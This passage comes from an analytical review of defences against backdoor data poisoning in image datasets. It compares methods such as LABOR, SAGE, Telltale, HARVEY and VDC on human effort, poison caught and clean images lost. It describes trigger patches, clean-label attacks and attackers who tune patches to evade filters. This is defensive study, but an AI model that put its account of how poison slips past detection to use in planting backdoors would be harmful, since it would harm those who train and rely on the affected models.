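The verified clean images are uncertain for the same reason. If 10% of the airplanes are poisoned and inspection barely helps, there is about an 18% chance that at least one of the two "clean" airplanes is poisoned too. With one such mistake, a poisoned image that resembles all three poisoned examples equally would still score about two thirds and be removed, as long as the other clean images have little influence. If both "clean" airplanes were poisoned, the score would drop just below 0.5 and the image would stay. Han and colleagues acknowledge that they did not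 test the effect of such mistakes.

SAGE is more practical after an attack has been discovered. Someone who has seen the finished model misclassify an input knows which label the attacker wanted, and in a clean-label attack all the poisoned images carry that label. In the CIFAR-10 tests, poisoned images made up 10% of one class, so searching only that class reduces the 3,400 draws to about 340. An expert still has to confirm that the images found are poisoned, and by then the model has already done some harm.

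Another detector could also supply the first examples. If the trigger is visible in a mosaic produced by Activation Clustering, the curator can take two poisoned images from that mosaic. But SAGE may add little where Activation Clustering already works. On Narcissus, Activation Clustering alone left a lower attack success rate than SAGE did.

The two images have to resemble the rest of the poison, however the curator finds them. Han and colleagues point out that an attacker could make the poisoned images less alike, though this would probably weaken the attack, and they have not tested SAGE against it. They also think SAGE may do worse on data unlike ordinary photographs, such as medical scans, because the network it uses to measure similarity was trained on CIFAR-100.

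## Human review compared with automated cleansing

Tagging clusters takes little human time. Reviewing 15 images from each of ten CIFAR-10 clusters requires 150 labels, while reviewing the full training set requires 50,000. Luo and colleagues give no times or prices, so the table uses assumed values of five seconds per image and a wage of $20 an hour.

| Dataset | Images inspected to tag clusters | Time and cost | Images in a full review | Time and cost |
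|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 150 | 13 minutes, $4 | 50,000 | 69 hours, $1,390 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 3,000 | 4 hours, $83 | 100,000 | 139 hours, $2,780 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 15,000 | 21 hours, $417 | about 1.28 million | 1,780 hours, $35,600 |

The saving depends on the number of images per class. With one cluster per class, the reviewer inspects 15 images per class, which is 0.3% of CIFAR-10 (5,000 images per class) but 3% of the 200-class dataset (500 per class). A wrong tag is also more likely when there are more classes. Getting all 200 tags right with 95% confidence could require inspecting 14,000 images, which would take 19 hours instead of four.

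### Costs beyond the labels

For CIFAR-10, computation takes much longer than human review. Training an ordinary classifier on it took 0.52 hours in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2025). LABOR trains one classifier before cleansing and another afterwards, and training the clustering network probably takes longer than both. A related method, described in *Training Set Cleansing of Backdoor Poisoning by Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang, Karami and colleagues, 2022), trained such a network for 1,000 passes over the data. Zhao and Wressnegger used 100 passes for their final classifier, and contrastive learning processes two versions of each image, so 1,000 passes would take roughly ten hours on the same hardware. Using a ready-made feature extractor avoids most of this computation.

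Five seconds per sample is also too short for many kinds of data. If a consumer complaint takes 30 seconds to read, tagging ten clusters takes 75 minutes and reading all 100,773 complaints takes 840 hours. Medical scans require a specialist, who costs far more than $20 an hour.

Replacing discarded clean data can cost more than the tagging. In the white-square test, LABOR deleted at least 4,753 clean images. Labelling that many new images would take 6.6 hours and cost $132, over 30 times the cost of the tagging, and the curator would have to find the images first.

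### Letting the supplied labels name the clusters

When poison is rare, the curator may not need a reviewer, because a program can give each cluster the most common supplied label among its members.

A cluster of 5,000 images might contain 4,125 frogs and about 97 images from each of the other nine classes. If the attacker has spread 500 poisoned images evenly over the nine classes other than airplanes, about 46 of them are frogs in this cluster. The program counts about 4,080 "frog" labels, 150 "airplane" labels and just under 100 of each other kind. It tags the cluster "frog", as a person would, but it uses all 5,000 labels, while the person looks at 15 images.

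Ordinary labelling mistakes don't change this. Even if 40% of all labels were wrong and every mislabelled frog was labelled "horse", about half of the labels in the cluster would still be "frog" and about a third would be "horse".

To change the tag, an attacker has to relabel a large part of one class. Let a be the share of the cluster that belongs to its most common class and b the share that belongs to the target class. If the attacker relabels a fraction r of the most common class, the two labels tie when a(1 − r) = b + ar, which gives

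r = (a − b) / (2a).

| Cluster of 5,000 images | Share of the most common class to relabel | Images to relabel in the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 82.5% frogs, 1.9% airplanes | 49% | about 2,010 |
| 60% cats, 30% dogs | 25% | 750 |
| 45% cats, 40% dogs | 6% | 125 |

In the first cluster, this is far more poison than a backdoor needs. In the second, 750 images are 1.5% of CIFAR-10, a realistic amount for an attacker who wants cats classified as dogs. The program would tag the cluster "dog", keep the poisoned cats and delete the clean ones. A person looking at the images would still see mostly cats.

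Human review also helps when many labels are wrong for reasons other than an attack. Suppose a supplier's software has swapped the codes for cats and dogs. Most images in the cat cluster are then labelled "dog", so a program that compares each label with the most common one in its cluster flags hardly any of the mislabelled images. A reviewer would notice the swap after a few pictures.

Missing labels are less of a problem. If only 1% of a 5,000-image cluster is labeled, those 50 labels are plenty to name the cluster, as long as it is fairly pure and the labels are a fair sample. The labels may not be a fair sample if most of them come from one untrusted supplier.

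For CIFAR-10 with 1% poison, the reviewer adds nothing to the result if all goes well. Luo and colleagues did not compare their human tags with tags taken from the labels, so we can't tell from their experiments how much the human feedback contributed. Collecting both kinds of tag is still worth $4, because a cluster where the two differ is either nearly tied or mislabelled on a large scale.

### Comparing each image with its neighbours

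Wang and colleagues go further and use neither clusters nor tags. They train a contrastive network on the suspect images without labels and use it to find each image's 2,500 most similar images, half the size of a CIFAR-10 class. If the most common label among these neighbours differs from the image's own label, the program rejects the image. For example, a poisoned frog image labelled "airplane" is rejected because most of its neighbours are clean images labelled "frog".

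With 1,000 CIFAR-10 images poisoned using a 3×3-pixel trigger patch, this filter rejected 96.8% of the poison and 11% of the clean images. It lost about as much clean data as LABOR, but without human help. However, it missed about 32 poisoned images, and a model trained on the filtered data still had an attack success rate of 68.9%.

To counter the remaining poison, Wang and colleagues put some of the rejected images back with new labels. If the labels of an image's neighbours agree strongly enough, the program gives the image that label. A poisoned image of a frog returns with the label "frog" and the patch still on it, which trains the model not to associate the patch with "airplane". This reduced attack success to 4.2%. Relabelling without filtering left it at 79.8%, so the method needs both steps.

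LABOR could likewise relabel suspects with their cluster's tag, but not every suspect, because the thousands of clean images in the wrong clusters would get false labels. Wang and colleagues relabel an image only if its neighbours agree more strongly than those of 80% of the accepted images.

On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, the method lowered accuracy from 94.45% to 91.71%, and Wang and colleagues suggest first checking whether a dataset is poisoned. They also tested an attacker who trains a similar network and designs a patch that makes poisoned images resemble airplanes to that network. Attack success after cleansing was 9.1% with a 3×3 patch and 33.4% with an 11×11 patch. They call the method robust against these attacks, but the result for the larger patch makes that hard to accept.

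### Detectors based on how a model learns

Several automated detectors delete far fewer clean samples. They rely on a model learning the rule "white square means airplane" differently from how it learns what frogs or airplanes look like.

Confusion Training, by Qi and colleagues, prevents a model from learning the ordinary classes. It trains the model on the suspect data and a small set of clean images, which get new random wrong labels at every step. The clean images count heavily in the training, so the model can't learn what a frog looks like. But they contain no white squares, so the model can still learn that a square means "airplane". The program then flags the suspect images whose given labels the model still predicts. The curator needs between 250 and 2,000 clean images, but they don't have to be labelled.

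SCAn, the detector from *Demon in the Variant*, treats a model's internal representation of an image as the sum of a class identity and a variation, such as lighting or pose, that works the same way in every class. If two identities fit a class better than one, SCAn flags the class as possibly poisoned. It needs clean images with accurate labels.

*Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced Telltale, which needs no clean data. Telltale trains a classifier in the usual way and, after each pass, records every item's loss, which measures how badly the model fits that item. It keeps the losses recorded after training has settled, compresses them, and uses a Fourier transform to describe how they fluctuate. It then flags items that lie outside the main cluster. Because it doesn't force the data into two groups, it can in principle leave a clean dataset almost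 untouched.

HARVEY, by Zhao and Wressnegger, trains a model to be as strongly backdoored as possible. It starts with the half of the data that an ordinary model fits best, which should include most of the poison. It trains a new model to learn this half and unlearn the rest, then uses that model to divide the data again. After repeated rounds, the model responds to the trigger but is poor at recognising ordinary objects. HARVEY treats an item as poisoned if this model assigns the item's supplied label a probability above one half. An earlier, less specialised model then helps to recover clean images of the target class that were wrongly flagged.

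The ranges in the table are for CIFAR-10 and come from each method's developers, except those for SCAn, which come from Qi and colleagues. The two entries marked as calculated are derived from published counts and rates.

| Method | What the curator needs | Poisoned images caught | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LABOR | About 150 inspected images | Not reported | At least 9.6% (calculated) |
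| Neighbour filter | Nothing extra | 96.8% | 11% |
| Confusion Training | 250–2,000 clean images | 96–100% | 0.3–3.5% |
| SCAn | Clean images with labels | 0–100% | 0–2% |
| Telltale | A record of losses during training | 96–99.9% | 0.1–0.6% |
| HARVEY | Nothing extra | 98.5–100% | 2–11% (calculated) |

SCAn caught at least 87% of the poison in eight of the eleven attacks and none in the other three, which were a partial backdoor and two attacks designed to make poisoned images look normal inside the model. Confusion Training caught at least 96% in all eleven. But when Gao and colleagues tested it on the clean-label attack Narcissus, it caught only 12%, while Telltale caught 95.5%.

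HARVEY's figures come mostly from tests with 10% poison, so they are little evidence of how well it works against an attacker who poisons 1%. It is fast, taking 0.95 hours on CIFAR-10, and after cleansing, attacks succeeded at most 1.43% of the time on the same type of network that Luo and colleagues mainly used.

False alarms on clean data matter especially because most datasets probably contain no backdoor. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, Telltale flagged 1.24% of the images. Confusion Training flagged 6.59% in tests by Gao and colleagues, but only 2.2% in tests by Qi and colleagues. ASSET flagged 37%, or about 18,500 images. Telltale would therefore complement LABOR better than ASSET would, especially since it also handles Narcissus.

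Telltale's results weaken the case for LABOR. At a poisoning rate of 1%, Telltale caught 99.9% of the images with a small patch and flagged 0.17% of the clean ones, or about 84 images. LABOR deleted more than 50 times as many clean images. The two papers share four authors, and Luo and colleagues describe Telltale in their review of earlier work, but they did not compare it with LABOR.

LABOR could still have an advantage when there is no trigger to learn. Telltale and Confusion Training both depend on the model learning poisoned items in an unusual way, which may not happen with an attack like FLIP that only changes labels.

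### Checking every image with a multimodal model

The closest substitute for a human reviewer is a model that can answer questions about images. *VDC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used such a model to compare every image with its label.

For each class, a language model writes questions that should get a "yes" if the label is right, such as "Can the object fly?" for "airplane". The multimodal model, InstructBLIP, then answers four of these questions about each CIFAR-10 image and describes the image in response to two general prompts. The language model judges whether the descriptions match the label. If fewer than half of the six answers fit, the program flags the image. An image of a frog labeled "airplane" fails most of these checks, whether the trigger is a white square or something else.

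When 9% of the images were poisoned, VDC caught 99.9% of the poisoned images on average and flagged 2.75% of the clean ones. When 0.9% were poisoned, it caught between 99.6% and 100%, depending on the trigger, and flagged 2.72% of the clean ones. It needed no clean data and no training on the suspect images. A simpler version, which used CLIP to measure how well each image matched its label, caught only 28% to 52% of the poisoned images.

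VDC also worked on images of ten dog breeds, where it caught 98.7% of the poisoned images and flagged 4.1% of the clean ones. This is an advantage over cluster tagging, because contrastive clusters of dog breeds can be too mixed to tag.

Zhu and colleagues also tested wrong labels without a trigger. When 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, VDC caught 98.8% of them if the errors were random and 99.6% if each wrong label was the next class in the list. VDC should therefore detect attacks like FLIP easily. Like LABOR, it can't detect clean-label attacks, since their labels are correct.

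The drawback of automated cleansing is computing time. Six answers for each of 50,000 images make 300,000 answers, which would take about eight hours at an assumed tenth of a second each. The language model would also need time to judge 100,000 descriptions. Zhu and colleagues used models from 2023, and today's models should make fewer mistakes.

A multimodal model could also do the tagging in LABOR by naming 15 images from each cluster. It would then name only 150 images instead of 50,000, but clean images in the wrong clusters, LABOR's main weakness, would remain a problem. A curator whose model can name images reliably is usually better off having it check all of them. Having the model tag only a sample makes more sense for datasets so large that checking every item is too expensive.

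*When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CASCADE, a more recent method that applies a similar comparison to images with captions instead of class labels. CASCADE first looks for captions that fit their images unusually badly. It treats the worst cases as examples of poison, then searches the uncertain cases for similar captions, since an attacker's captions all describe the same target.

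On CC3M, a large collection of captioned images, catching all the poison meant flagging 5.79% of the clean pairs on average. The researchers could choose the threshold for this because they knew which pairs were poisoned, but a curator wouldn't know. Chen and colleagues therefore provide a way to set a limit on the share of poison that the second stage misses. The limit holds only if the poison found in the first stage is typical of the rest.

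### Having people review only the suspects

To avoid losing thousands of clean images, a curator could have people check LABOR's list and restore the images with correct labels. Reviewing the 5,253 images listed in the white-square test would take 7.3 hours, compared with 69 hours for a full review.

Zeng and colleagues found that professional annotators missed 10.8% of dirty-label poison and flagged 9.13% of clean images. These error rates give a good idea of how well human review of LABOR's list would work, because the tests had almost the same share of poison.

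Suppose LABOR missed ten of the 500 poisoned images, as the miss formula predicts. The list then contains the other 490 and 4,763 clean images. A reviewer with these error rates would restore about 4,330 clean images, but also 53 poisoned ones. With the ten that LABOR missed, the training set would contain 63 poisoned images. That is about twice as many as survived the filter by Wang and colleagues, and more than the 50 that can be enough for a backdoor with a small patch, so the backdoor would quite possibly survive the review.

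Requiring two people to approve each image would reduce the number of poisoned images restored to about six, if their mistakes were independent. The table compares this with other plans for the same dataset. Every figure is calculated from measured error rates, and none of these plans has been tested as a whole.

| Plan | Human time | Poisoned images left | Clean images lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LABOR, delete every suspect | 13 minutes | 10 | 4,763 |
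| LABOR, one person reviews the suspects | 7.5 hours | 63 | 435 |
| LABOR, two people must approve a suspect | 13.6 hours | 16 | 830 |
| LABOR, VDC reviews the suspects | 13 minutes | 10–12 | 130 |
| One person checks every image | 69 hours | 54 | 4,520 |
| VDC checks every image | None | 0–2 | 1,350 |
| Telltale checks every image | None | 0–1 | 84 |

A full review by one person is the worst plan in the table. It takes the most time, loses almost as many clean images as deleting every suspect, and leaves five times as much poison.

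The error rates would probably differ on a list of suspects. The poisoned images on it are mostly ordinary frogs and trucks labelled "airplane", so people may catch more than 89% of them. The clean images are those the clustering misplaced, so both people and models are likely to make more mistakes on them than on average. VDC in particular may restore fewer clean images than the table suggests.

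Reviewers could also relabel the poisoned images they find instead of deleting them. The training set would then contain about 437 images with a white square and the correct label, alongside the 63 still labeled "airplane". The results of Wang and colleagues suggest that this could greatly weaken the backdoor, although their program chose the images and labels automatically.

### Which method suits which dataset

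For ordinary photographs in familiar classes, a curator has little reason to rely on LABOR. VDC and Telltale both lose much less clean data than LABOR at a 1% poisoning rate and should leave less poison. They also complement each other, since VDC can find wrong labels without a trigger and Telltale can find at least some clean-label attacks. Deleting everything that either method flagged would remove at most about 1,430 clean images, or 2.9%, from the white-square dataset, which is a modest loss when a backdoor could do serious harm.

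False alarms matter even more at lower poisoning rates. With 50 poisoned images instead of 500, LABOR would still delete thousands of clean images, and VDC would delete about 1,360. Telltale flagged only 0.22% of the clean images at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, the lowest rate at which Gao and colleagues tested it with a dirty-label attack.

Telltale is a poor choice for large-scale mislabelling because it looks for outliers, and mislabelled images that make up half of a class are not outliers. VDC still works because it judges each image separately. A person can also find the problem by tagging clusters, and a few minutes of this is more useful here than a sophisticated detector.

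Human review of the suspects makes most sense for small, valuable datasets. In the COVID_CT test, LABOR deleted 29 of about 800 scans, which are hard to replace, and at most ten of the 29 were poisoned. At a minute per scan, a radiologist could check the 29 in half an hour and restore most of the clean ones, while checking the whole dataset would take over 13 hours. A general multimodal model may not be reliable enough for this work.

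VDC as published doesn't apply to sound or network traffic, because it answers questions about images. Telltale doesn't depend on the type of data, and Gao and colleagues also tested it on sound and text. LABOR can still be used if the data form clear clusters and someone can recognise what each cluster contains. A reviewer can recognise a few spoken digits in a minute or two, but needs expert help with packet sizes and timings. In the network-traffic test, LABOR deleted 37,835 records, of which at least 16,205 were clean. Reviewing all the deleted records at five seconds each would take 53 hours, so deleting them is the sensible choice in a dataset of more than two million.
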